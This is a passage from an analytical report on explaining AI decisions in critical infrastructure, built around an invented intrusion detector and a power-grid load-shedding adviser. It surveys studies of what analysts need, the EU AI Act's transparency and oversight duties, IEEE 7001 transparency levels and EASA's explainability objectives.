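The largest study of analysts' preferences had similar findings. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24: nine who triage alerts, eleven who investigate incidents and four threat hunters or senior analysts. During triage, interviewees wanted a short summary, known signs of an attack and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. "Diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down," one said. They also wanted local context, such as whether this user had ever opened this file at this hour, and an explanation of how an alert related to others, since several alerts may be stages of one attack.

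A smaller study, *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), complicates this. Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one organisation's SOC. Each saw two alerts about a network scan, in which someone probes a machine for weaknesses. One came from a hand-written rule that fires when an address sends more than 50 packets in a second. The other came from a neural network, and interviewees saw it first without an explanation and then with explanations from LIME and SHAP, two widely used feature-attribution methods. Each explanation was a table of the three most influential inputs, with some notes. The top entry in the SHAP table was a protocol field with the value "ipv6-no" and an importance of 0.18.

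The interviewees found the rule-based alert easy to understand. They thought the neural network's alert required more knowledge, and they saw no time advantage in either. One liked that the attributions pointed to values "I never would have thought of checking". Many interviewees wanted to know more about the model than LIME or SHAP provided. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had thought global explanations were for developers and had planned to hide such details from analysts.

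The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. People have time to wonder how a model works during an interview, but not when forty alerts are waiting. Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees said they skipped long explanations during urgent work and looked for more detail when writing reports or investigating afterwards. Rastogi and colleagues recommend the obvious design, a short explanation with the rest a click away.

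Managers want even more explained. In *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts from 23 organisations, most of them in senior management, with an average of 15 years' experience. The experts wanted to see the parameters behind each result to judge whether it was correct. They also wanted to know how the model works, what data it learned from and what infrastructure it runs on. Those are sensible questions for someone deciding whether to buy System A. If the same person writes them into the specification for alerts, though, the analyst handling an alert will get an explanation suited to a developer.

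Too much explanation can cancel out the time AI saves. Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, call this "explanation load". Analysts sort through fewer raw events but must also read and verify confidence scores, attributions and evidence trails. The 2025 study drew on 12 interviews. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, an AI-written, staff-edited news item from 2026, gives the total as 32 and reports the same pattern.

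Singh's interviewees also cared whether they could defend a decision to a regulator, a lawyer or an internal auditor. This makes stated preferences harder to interpret, because an analyst may want a long evidence trail that would help in an audit even if it doesn't help catch intruders.

More worryingly, Rastogi and colleagues report that participants were willing to accept less accurate AI outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Support for this finding is thin, resting largely on one analyst's remark that extra information that was "60%" accurate could still save time about 60% of the time. Accepting lower accuracy to save time might be reasonable for false alerts, but it is a bad trade-off for the 99 real attacks a day that System A detects.

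Their paper also includes a curve showing that trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much. The researchers drew it by rating interview statements for trust and level of detail, so it summarises opinions. In a pilot where analysts triaged ten alerts, explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut the average time from 4.1 minutes to 3.3. The results cover time, mental workload and trust, but not missed attacks.

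Giving analysts what they ask for may not improve their decisions. Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Know Why, but Still Rely* by asking 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge to block malicious internet domains. Explanations lowered their trust in the AI and did not improve their performance.

### Working out an operator's needs from their goals

Another approach is to study the operator's job without asking about explanations. In a goal-directed task analysis, the researcher identifies the operator's goal, divides it into sub-goals, lists the decisions each one involves and works out what information each decision requires. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) applies this method to people directing groups of robots. It then sorts the information by the three levels of situation awareness, the psychologist Mica Endsley's term for a person's grasp of what is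 going on. The levels are perceiving the facts, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next.

Ofte (2024), in *The awareness of operators*, carried out the first such analysis in a SOC for critical infrastructure. Ofte interviewed operators and their leaders, read documents and incident reports, and watched the team handle real incidents. The study sets out the operators' hierarchy of goals, every decision they make during an escalated incident and all the information they need. Operators prioritised goals and used information differently in network incidents than in security incidents, so one fixed alert screen may not suit both.

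A much smaller version for alert 412 might look like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep intruders out of the substations |
| Sub-goal | Find out who is using the technician's account |
| Decision | Close the alert, phone the technician or suspend the account |
| Perception | Time and address of the login, the two failed attempts |
| Comprehension | Whether the technician is working tonight, and from where |
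| Projection | Which breakers an intruder could open with this account |

System A's log records cover only the perception row. Answering the comprehension questions requires the rota and a phone call, and answering the projection question requires the company's list of access rights. A team that started by asking how to explain the model could easily have missed the questions about comprehension and projection.

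The analysis also shows how much depends on the rota. If the analyst is going to suspend accounts because of the rota, the screen should show when somebody last updated it, and the instruction should probably be to phone the technician first. Both changes are possible without a better explanation of the model.

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), a paper on self-driving cars, adapts the three levels to AI itself: what the system decided, why it decided that, and what it will decide in the next similar situation. The third could help the engineer using System B. An engineer who knows which line the system would choose next if the shortfall grew to 40 MW can warn the people on that line.

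The weakness of task analysis is that it starts from how people work now. If the SOC's analysts habitually trust the rota too much, the analysis may record the rota as something they need and leave the habit in place.

### Affected people need a reason and a way to object

The care home's manager knows nothing about System B and has no reason to learn. But the manager knows that there is a care home on line 14, and System B did not have that information. A useful explanation lets the manager see that this fact matters.

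> We cut off your electricity from 18:10 to 19:00 on 14 January because power stations could not meet demand and a wider blackout might have followed. Software ranked the lines to disconnect, and an engineer approved the ranking. Your line was near the top partly because our register lists no hospital, care home or other priority site on it. If that is wrong, you can call us, and we will correct the register and review the decision.

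The developer's version contains the same fact but would be useless to the manager, who would have to spot "no priority site on the register" among loads and simulation results and recognise it as the mistake. Feature attribution does not solve this. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study of an automated financial adviser in which SHAP explanations failed to improve users' understanding.

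Schmude and colleagues took the opposite approach and let people ask their own questions. They recruited 24 participants from a job agency and an apartment complex of mostly retired people. Each participant had to decide whether to adopt an AI system, either one that predicts job prospects or a health wristband for elderly care, and could question a researcher about it for two 15-minute periods. Participants who thought the system was risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it operated. The answers made participants more confident, but they had trouble judging how well they had understood.

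These participants were considering a system that had not yet harmed them, so the findings may not apply to someone who has just lost power for an evening. If they do, the care home's residents will want to know why the company uses software to rank homes for disconnection at all, and the letter should answer that before it describes the ranking. The draft gives the reason for the power cut but doesn't explain that the company uses System B because the engineer has to choose among 62 lines very quickly.

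European law gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions, but an explanation does not necessarily help them object. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. It distinguishes information that is enough to start a review from information enough to overturn the decision. The sentence about the register is enough to start a review. To show that the decision was wrong, the manager would need evidence that System B would have ranked line 14 lower if the care home had been on the register, which only the company's logs and a rerun of the model can provide.

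A power cut that ended weeks ago can't be undone, so the manager's only remedies are compensation or a better ranking next time. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) gives the example of teachers in Houston who lost their contracts after an algorithmic decision, and argues that people in such a position still get little information about how the decision was made or how to challenge it. A teacher can at least ask for the job back, but with System B the most valuable time to object is before the shortfall, which is a good reason to let customers check their own entry in the register.

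### People who belong to two groups

The technician whose account System A flagged is an affected person that night, but may be an operator on other nights, isolating equipment at a substation because System A raised an alert there.

Security tools routinely link network events to individual people. At the university SOC, the agent's usual searches end by identifying the device's owner. The managers in Roch and colleagues' 2024 interviews generally welcomed AI for technical monitoring but had ethical and legal concerns about using it to monitor people, and they rejected using AI to correct staff misbehaviour automatically. System A can't separate technical monitoring from monitoring people, because a login is both a technical event and a record of what somebody did.

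The technician might receive this:

> At 02:41 our security software flagged a login to your account because it came from a connection you had not used before and followed two failed attempts. The rota did not show you on call, so an analyst suspended the account. If the login was yours, you can tell the security desk. Someone who did not handle the alert will review the case and correct your record.

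Unlike the care home's manager, the technician could also use the analyst's version, because someone who works on the network can read the three log records. The technician may recognise the unfamiliar address as their own phone's connection, which would settle the alert faster than anything System A could add. But if an intruder logged in, a message sent to the account would warn them, and if the technician is the attacker, the details would show them what to avoid next time. The analyst should therefore phone the technician, ask where they are working from, and verify the answer before sharing the log records.

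The control-room engineer also goes from operator to affected person. During the shortfall, the engineer needs four short sentences. At the inquiry into the care home, the engineer's job may depend on what they contained. The note that the register was 11 months old was accurate and relevant, but it also lets the company argue that the engineer knew the register might be wrong and disconnected line 14 anyway. If the engineer had no time to check the register, the warning did little for the care home and mainly shifted blame to the engineer.

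## What the EU AI Act and other official rules require

An inquiry into the power cut at the care home would have to establish what the law required the company to record and to show the engineer. In the European Union, most duties of this kind come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Act bans a few uses of AI, places light duties or none on most others, and sets detailed requirements only for systems it classes as high-risk. One reason for the law, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision.

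The duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system. System A's supplier is a provider, and the grid operator is a deployer. If the operator's own staff built System B, the operator is both.

### Four duties that bear on explanation

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for use, and to be designed so that people can oversee them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended text with the changes marked. The tests in the table are examples, because the Act sets no threshold for meeting any of these requirements.

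| Duty | Main audience | A possible test for System B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Authorities and outside assessors | An engineer who did not build System B repeats the documented accuracy test and gets the same figures |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Investigators and staff who monitor the system | A tester picks ten past rankings and reproduces each one from the logs |
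| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The deployer, including its operators | Engineers read the instructions, then correctly state what a ranking leaves out |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Operators | In a simulator, engineers reject rankings that the tester knows to be wrong |

The 400-page manual that System A's supplier delivered resembles the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. This documentation must let authorities assess whether the system complies, and an annex lists what it must contain, including the system's general logic, the main design choices, the training data and the test results. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The supplier doesn't have to give the documentation to the grid operator, which may never see it.

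Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. However, the Act gives a minimum list of what to record only for certain biometric systems. A supplier could therefore log System B's inputs and rankings but not what appeared on the engineer's screen, which the inquiry would need. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For a power cut on 14 January, the six-month minimum ends in mid-July. A company that expects questions from a regulator or a court should set a longer period.

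Article 13 comes closest to an explainability requirement. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately, but the Act doesn't define "sufficiently". The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its ability to explain its output. System B's supplier could therefore argue that an engineer who has read the instructions can interpret a ranking without a separate explanation each time. That argument would be hard to make for a bare score of 0.97. Requirement A1, under which System A must attach log records to every alert, is more specific than anything in Article 13.

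Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. A brief mention in annual training might satisfy this last duty without changing anyone's decisions, so testing people's behaviour is more informative.

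Suppose the company wants evidence that engineers reject more than 90% of rankings that would wrongly cut off a hospital. It runs simulated shortfalls, and engineers reject all 29 such rankings. If the true rate were only 90%, a run like that would be unlikely:

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

The company can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is above 90%, provided the 29 cases are reasonably independent. Real shortfalls are too rare to provide this evidence in a reasonable time. The tester should also mix the wrong rankings with many correct ones, since an engineer who expects a wrong ranking in every exercise will check more carefully than on an ordinary evening.

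### System A and the cybersecurity exception

These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify either as part of a product that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment, or by having one of the uses listed in Annex III to the Act. AI in rail and aviation products generally comes under those sectors' own laws, and the EU plans to add corresponding requirements to them. Power grids come under point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

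System A probably falls outside point 2. Recital 55 in the Act's explanatory preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, describes a very similar system, which monitors traffic on a grid's communication networks, looks for suspicious patterns and alerts security staff. The Commission does not class this system as high-risk and notes that it operates independently of the systems that control the physical grid.

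The exception makes sense because a detector that only sends alerts cannot open a breaker, and a false alert mostly wastes an analyst's time. Other EU laws already deal with cybersecurity. Security teams also have to update their detectors quickly as attackers change their methods, and a formal assessment could slow them down.

The first argument against the exception is that System A misses some attacks, and an undetected intruder could open breakers and cut off the same care home. The European Union's 2026 amendment defines safety components to include those whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that this can include systems that seem unrelated to safety. Although a recital can guide how a court reads an article, it cannot override the article.

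A supplier's argument that the intruder causes the harm and the detector only fails to prevent it would apply equally to a fire alarm, yet the Commission lists an AI system that controls fire alarms in a data centre as high-risk. Treating the two differently looks more like a policy choice than a consequence of the definition. Still, the recital and the draft example both favour System A's supplier, so the company should not count on the Act to get its analysts better explanations.

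The word "solely" also limits the exception. If the company let System A block suspicious commands automatically, the detector would no longer be independent of the physical grid and would no longer fit the Commission's example.

### System B and the meaning of "safety component"

System B is harder to classify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing on the draft guidelines, lists three conditions that a system must meet to be high-risk. It must be a safety component, it must help manage or operate one of the types of infrastructure in point 2, and the organisation using it must be a "critical entity". National governments designate critical entities under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one grid company but not at a smaller one without that designation.

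If the invented company is a critical entity, the remaining question is whether System B is a safety component. The draft guidelines require a safety component to have a direct protective function, such as limiting possible harm or reducing its consequences, and exclude systems that merely inform people or improve efficiency. System B's purpose seems protective, since it helps the control room prevent a wider blackout while keeping hospitals connected. However, it only produces a ranking and an engineer makes the decision, so it may count as a system that merely informs people.

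In the Commission's examples, a system that detects anomalies in grid data and supports decisions about load distribution or shutdown procedures is high-risk. The Commission excludes from this category a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that staff can switch loads, because it is one precaution among several, does not act by itself and causes no outage if its warning is wrong.

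That last reason doesn't apply to System B. If its ranking is wrong and the engineer accepts it, the wrong people lose power within minutes. The engineer could reject the ranking, but has little time to check 62 lines. System B therefore seems closer to the high-risk example.

Another draft example, a system that forecasts grid imbalances perhaps 15 minutes ahead, makes the boundary less clear. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but excludes the system because it sees no direct link to harm. This is difficult to reconcile with the amended Act, under which a system qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its stated purpose is only to assist users or improve performance. System B's supplier could use the forecasting example to argue that its product is just an optimisation tool.

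These examples do not bind a court. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission scheduled the final version for the end of 2026. Until the classification is clearer, the company would be wise to plan for System B being high-risk, because adding logs and override controls to a finished system costs more than including them in the design.

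### The customer's missing right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article excludes systems under point 2 of Annex III (European Commission, *Article 86*).

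The care home's residents therefore have no right under Article 86, whether or not System B is a safety component of the electricity supply. If it is, it comes under point 2 and the exception applies. If it isn't, it is not high-risk on this ground, so Article 86 does not apply.

The Act gives no reason for the exception, but there are some possible ones. Most systems under point 2 act on equipment. A pressure sensor in a water network, for example, makes no decision about a particular customer. Explanations might also expose weaknesses in infrastructure, and a similar caution is reflected in the requirement that providers register these systems at national level instead of in the EU database. A practical concern is that one shortfall may disconnect thousands of people, who could all demand an explanation on the same day.

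These reasons fit System B poorly. Its ranking helps decide which homes lose power, which can be dangerous for someone who depends on medical equipment. The letter to the care home's manager would tell an attacker very little, and one letter could go to everyone on the same line. Where details are sensitive, Article 86 already allows EU or national law to restrict the right, so excluding all critical infrastructure seems broader than necessary. The exclusion also removes a way of finding mistakes in the register.

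The residents may also have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which gives people information about the logic behind some fully automated decisions. According to an opinion from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the AI Act's right matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A resident could similarly argue that System B's ranking is an automated decision if an engineer nearly always accepts it. But the GDPR covers personal data, and a ranking of lines by load and location may not involve any.

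Article 26 of the AI Act may help a little. It requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system from Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them, and it has no exception for point 2. If disconnecting a line counts as a decision about the people on it, the company would have to tell residents that it had used System B, but not why their line was ranked near the top.

The technician whose account the analyst suspended could be in a stronger position than the residents. Point 4 of Annex III covers AI intended for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. If System A was intended for this as well as for catching intruders, it could be high-risk under point 4, and Article 86 applies to systems under that point. The technician might then have a right to an explanation if they faced disciplinary action based on alert 412.

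### When the duties start

Most of the Act's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the duties for high-risk systems start later. An EU amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons stated in the amendment are delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. If the shortfall happens in January 2027, the company will have no duty under Articles 11 to 14, regardless of how the Commission classifies System B.

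According to McCann FitzGerald, a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The amendment also exempts units sold after the deadline if the supplier lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model before it and the design is unchanged.

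This matters more for a power grid than for an office because operational technology stays in use much longer. A private grid company could install System B in November 2027 and still be running it in 2042 without the logs that Article 12 requires. But developers usually retrain AI systems within that time as the network changes, and at some point retraining may amount to a significant change in design. The company should ask its supplier to state in the contract which updates would bring the system under the Act.

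### Harmonised standards

The EU plans to use harmonised standards to give engineers something more specific than "sufficiently transparent". The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these at the Commission's request, and the Commission then publishes a reference to each one in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, explains that a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. Authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but they can challenge this if they have evidence against it. Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use one has to show compliance another way.

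In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas the request covers, including logging, transparency and human oversight. Once a standard's reference is in the Official Journal, an annex shows which of its clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

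By October 2026 only one of these standards, EN 18286, had reached that point. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as a standard for AI providers' quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. A quality management system is a set of procedures for running a company, which settle matters such as who approves a design and who handles complaints. System A's supplier could follow the standard and still send analysts a score without reasons.

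The standards that matter most here remain drafts. An early version covered logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, as ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, a Serbian catalogue entry, shows. CEN and CENELEC have since divided it into three parts:

- **Logging.** iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* records that this part went out for formal comment in May 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes it as the European counterpart of an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which was then closer to completion.
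- **Transparency.** StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes this part as a set of terms, concepts, requirements and guidance that is not specific to any sector.
- **Human oversight.** The German standards institute DIN (2026) invited public comments on this part until 7 October 2026.

A transparency standard that covers every sector is unlikely to specify how many log records an analyst can read during triage, or how quickly an engineer needs System B's reasons. The company will probably have to set those thresholds itself, even after the standards are complete.

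### Official advice on operational technology

The most relevant advice outside the Act is the guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and its partner agencies, including Australia's, published in December 2025. It is not legally binding, but in some respects it goes further than the Act. It covers AI that detects threats as well as AI that supports control-room decisions, so it applies to System A and System B whether or not they count as safety components. It also advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. The Act allows this but regulates the high-risk systems that do it.

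The guidance mainly addresses the organisations that own and run infrastructure. It advises them to demand information from suppliers about the AI in their products, keep people involved in decisions and plan for AI failures. Article 13 places the main burden on the provider, who has to prepare the instructions. The approaches complement each other because the grid company depends on the supplier to know what is in the training data, but is the only one that knows how its staff use the rota.

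The guidance leaves open whether explanation tools are good enough for operational technology, whereas Article 14 of the Act assumes that suppliers can build systems whose output people can interpret.

In the United States, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. It lists "explainable and interpretable" and "accountable and transparent" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Organisations can adapt it to their sector through documents called profiles. Like the Act, it sets no threshold that an assessor could apply to alert 412.

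A company can make any of this advice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. McCann FitzGerald notes that, under the draft guidelines, a critical entity doesn't have to tell a supplier that it has been designated as critical and can demand high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents. The grid operator could do the same for System A, even though the Act probably exempts that system, and add requirements A1 to A3 with their thresholds. The contract would then require the supplier to give the analysts an explanation, and the company could enforce this without waiting for December 2027. A customer who loses power isn't a party to that contract, so the company would have to make a separate promise to its customers, for example in its terms of service.

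## Standards that set levels of transparency an assessor can check

A company that writes transparency into a supplier's contract needs wording that an outside assessor can apply. Requirements A1 to A3 fit one intrusion detector, and drafting a similar set for every system the company buys would take a lot of work. IEEE 7001, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in March 2022, provides a general scale. The definitions and levels below come from the draft of the standard, which Winfield and colleagues described in 2021.

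### Transparency as something to measure

The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and meaningful to that stakeholder. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can follow. The draft also covers software that only makes recommendations, so it applies to System B, where an engineer makes the final decision.

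Unlike energy consumption, transparency has no unit of measurement, but Winfield and colleagues argue that it is still testable because people can tell different degrees of it apart. After an accident, for example, an investigator may be unable to discover anything, or may have a detailed timeline of events. The working group therefore chose a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable) and wrote each level as a property that a system either has or lacks. This argument shows that transparency can be ranked, but not that it can be measured like energy.

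Level 1 describes what a well-designed system of the time already had or could easily add. The group deliberately set the higher levels above normal practice, and some relied on techniques still at the research stage in 2021.

### Five groups, each with its own scale

A system gets a separate result for each of five groups. The table gives each group's lowest level and one higher level, based on the paper's definitions and examples.

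| Group | Level 1 | A higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual on how the system behaves in different circumstances | Level 3: the system answers "why did you just do that?" |
| General public and bystanders | The system identifies itself as a machine | Level 2: information about the data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | Documents showing how the maker tested the system | Level 3: a simulation of the system |
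| Accident investigators | A recording of the situation around the system | Level 4: a log of the reasons for its main decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management | Level 4: full audit trails, including for ethical risk assessment |

The investigators' scale is cumulative, so a system at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. The users' scale is not cumulative, so a designer can provide a system that answers "what would you do if…?" (level 4) without turning the manual into an interactive simulation (level 2). Nobody has defined level 5 for users.

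A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A toy with a printed manual would qualify, so Winfield and colleagues warn that only calling a system "compliant" would be misleading. A proper claim lists the level reached for every group. The draft leaves the decision about how transparent a particular system should be to an ethical risk assessment, in which the company works out what harm the system could do.

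### Specifying a level and assessing one

The draft has two procedures. A System Transparency Specification, carried out before or during design, sets the levels a system will need. A System Transparency Assessment records the levels an existing system achieves, with evidence for each.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with nextVac, a fictional company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell them to hospitals and care homes. Its staff visit healthcare sites and ask nurses, facilities managers and contractors about cleaning. The staff then specify levels 1 and 2 for users, which means a manual and an interactive visual guide. They decide against levels 3 and 4 because the robot has only a few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds.

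For the public, nextVac specifies level 2, with visible cues that show where the sensors are and published information about what the robot stores. Certifiers get a simulation (level 3). Investigators get a log of the robot's main decisions (level 3) but not the reasons for them, because the robot doesn't learn. Lawyers get complete audit trails (level 4). The company then designs the product, assesses its ethical risks and revises the specification if necessary.

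The most useful part of this example is the explanation of why nextVac did not aim for a higher level. If a later version of the robot learns, the reason "the robot doesn't learn" no longer applies, and the company knows which level to reconsider.

The paper's example of an assessment is RoboTED, an invented talking teddy bear. The original design had no data logger, but an earlier risk assessment had recommended one. Winfield and colleagues assumed that the designers had added it, so they gave RoboTED level 2 for accident investigators. In a real assessment, the assessor should insist on seeing the logger work.

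### Levels for System B

The grid operator might specify the following levels for its load-shedding adviser:

| Group | Level | What the company would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users (control-room engineers) | 1, 3 and 4 | A manual, reasons for each ranking, answers to "what if" questions |
| General public | 2 | A public notice about System B and the data in its register |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | A simulation that the regulator can run |
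| Accident investigators | 4 | A log of inputs, rankings and reasons |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Audit trails, including for updates to the register |

The engineers need level 3 because they have to decide whether to accept a ranking. The draft describes a robot explaining what it has just done, so its wording doesn't quite fit System B, which has to explain a ranking before the engineer acts. Level 4 lets an engineer ask which line would come next if the shortfall grew to 40 MW. Level 2 would add little, because the engineers already train on a simulator.

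For certifiers, level 3 allows a regulator to enter hypothetical shortfalls and see which lines System B picks. Higher levels may involve access to the source code. The company decides against giving that access because an intruder could steal any extra copy of the code.

Investigators of the power cut at the care home would need to know why line 14 ranked first, so they get level 4. Level 5 would require special tools for viewing the log, but the company can replay it in its simulator. The lawyers' audit trails matter because a court may want to know who was responsible for updating the register, which was 11 months old.

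The public scale fits System B badly. Its lowest level is meant to keep people from mistaking a machine for a person, but customers will never interact with System B. The higher levels, as Winfield and colleagues describe them, add warnings and information about data. The care home's manager wants the reason for one decision. The draft offers users something closer to that, but the manager isn't a user. Affected people therefore get less from this standard than developers or operators do.

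Suppose an assessor examines the finished System B and finds that it logs its inputs, rankings and reasons in the supplier's own format. Level 3 for investigators requires a log that follows an open or industry standard. Because the scale is cumulative, System B gets only level 2, even though it records the reasons that level 4 requires. Winfield and colleagues acknowledged that no such logging standard existed for robots in general. The international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 may eventually help, but until then the result understates what an inquiry could learn from System B.

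### Aviation's two kinds of explanation

Aviation has gone further than other sectors in working out what an explanation must achieve. Its established software standard, DO-178C, relies on tracing each requirement through the design to the code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that this fails for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training rather than a written design.

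The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, last updated as Issue 02 in March 2024. The paper lists numbered objectives for an "applicant", the company seeking approval, and suggests what would count as meeting many of them.

The paper separates two kinds of explainability. Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 are for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who need to understand the model during development or after an event. Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 are for the people using the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

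How much explanation users need depends on the system's role. At Level 1A, the AI improves what people perceive without changing how they work, and EASA considers the existing rules on interface design sufficient. At Level 1B, the AI helps people choose, for example by suggesting a diversion route, and they need explanations to judge the suggestion. At Level 3B, no one uses the system, so only engineers, authorities and investigators need explanations.

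System B clearly resembles a Level 1B system. System A is closer to Level 1A, for which EASA's example is an enhanced display of nearby aircraft. Its analysts might therefore get no explanations beyond what ordinary interface design requires, a poor result for people who receive 1,000 false alerts a day. EASA's scheme classifies systems by how much the AI does, not by how often it is wrong. That may work in a cockpit, where a display with 91% false alarms would be unlikely to gain approval.

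### What would satisfy EASA's objectives

EXP-09 requires the applicant to record enough data for someone to explain afterwards what the system did and how the user worked with it. EASA expects recording to start automatically when the system starts or earlier. Investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify when cooperation between the person and the AI broke down. That may require voice recordings or images of the person's workstation.

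This is more specific than Article 12 of the AI Act, which would let System B's supplier leave out what was on the engineer's screen. To test it, the company could give the recording of a simulated shortfall to someone who wasn't there. That person would write down what the engineer saw and did, and the tester would compare that account with a video of the exercise.

The organisation using the system and the applicant also use the recordings for routine safety monitoring. For accidents and incidents, EASA considers only official safety investigations, which aim to prevent a recurrence and not to assign blame, whereas IEEE 7001 has a separate transparency scale for lawyers. The engineer who disconnected line 14 has good reason to want to know whether the recording will be used in a safety investigation or a legal case.

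EXP-13 requires the applicant to "define the level of abstraction of the explanations", meaning how much detail they contain. The applicant must consider the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. EASA expects short explanations when time is critical and allows longer ones when the workload is low.

System B's explanation for the engineer during the shortfall is 46 words long and takes about 14 seconds to read at 200 words a minute. A 500-word report would take two and a half minutes. The company could support its choice of the short explanation by showing it to engineers for 15 seconds and then asking them to state the main reason and the main doubt, which is the age of the register.

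EASA's suggestion that a user who trusts the system may accept less detail is more questionable, because an engineer who trusts System B too much most needs the warning about the register. The company therefore shouldn't let users switch that warning off.

EXP-15 requires the applicant to define when the explanation will be available, and EXP-16 requires the system to give more detail on request. EASA also counts what people learn in training as "latent explainability", because it helps them interpret the system's behaviour later.

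For example, EASA would want the crew to know before an AI system lowers an aircraft's landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs. According to the paper, a real-time explanation also has no benefit when a situation is time-critical. That makes sense if the AI acts by itself, but System B's engineer has to make the decision. The evidence for System B could be timestamps from 200 simulated shortfalls showing that the reasons always appeared with the ranking.

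**Validity.** Under EXP-17, "the applicant should ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the user's task. EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not the one on validity. Its paper also doesn't define what makes an explanation valid.

One reading is that the explanation must describe the model accurately. If System B reports that line 14 ranked first partly because the register lists no priority site there, the tester can add the care home to the register and run the ranking again. If the explanation is accurate, line 14 should drop in the ranking.

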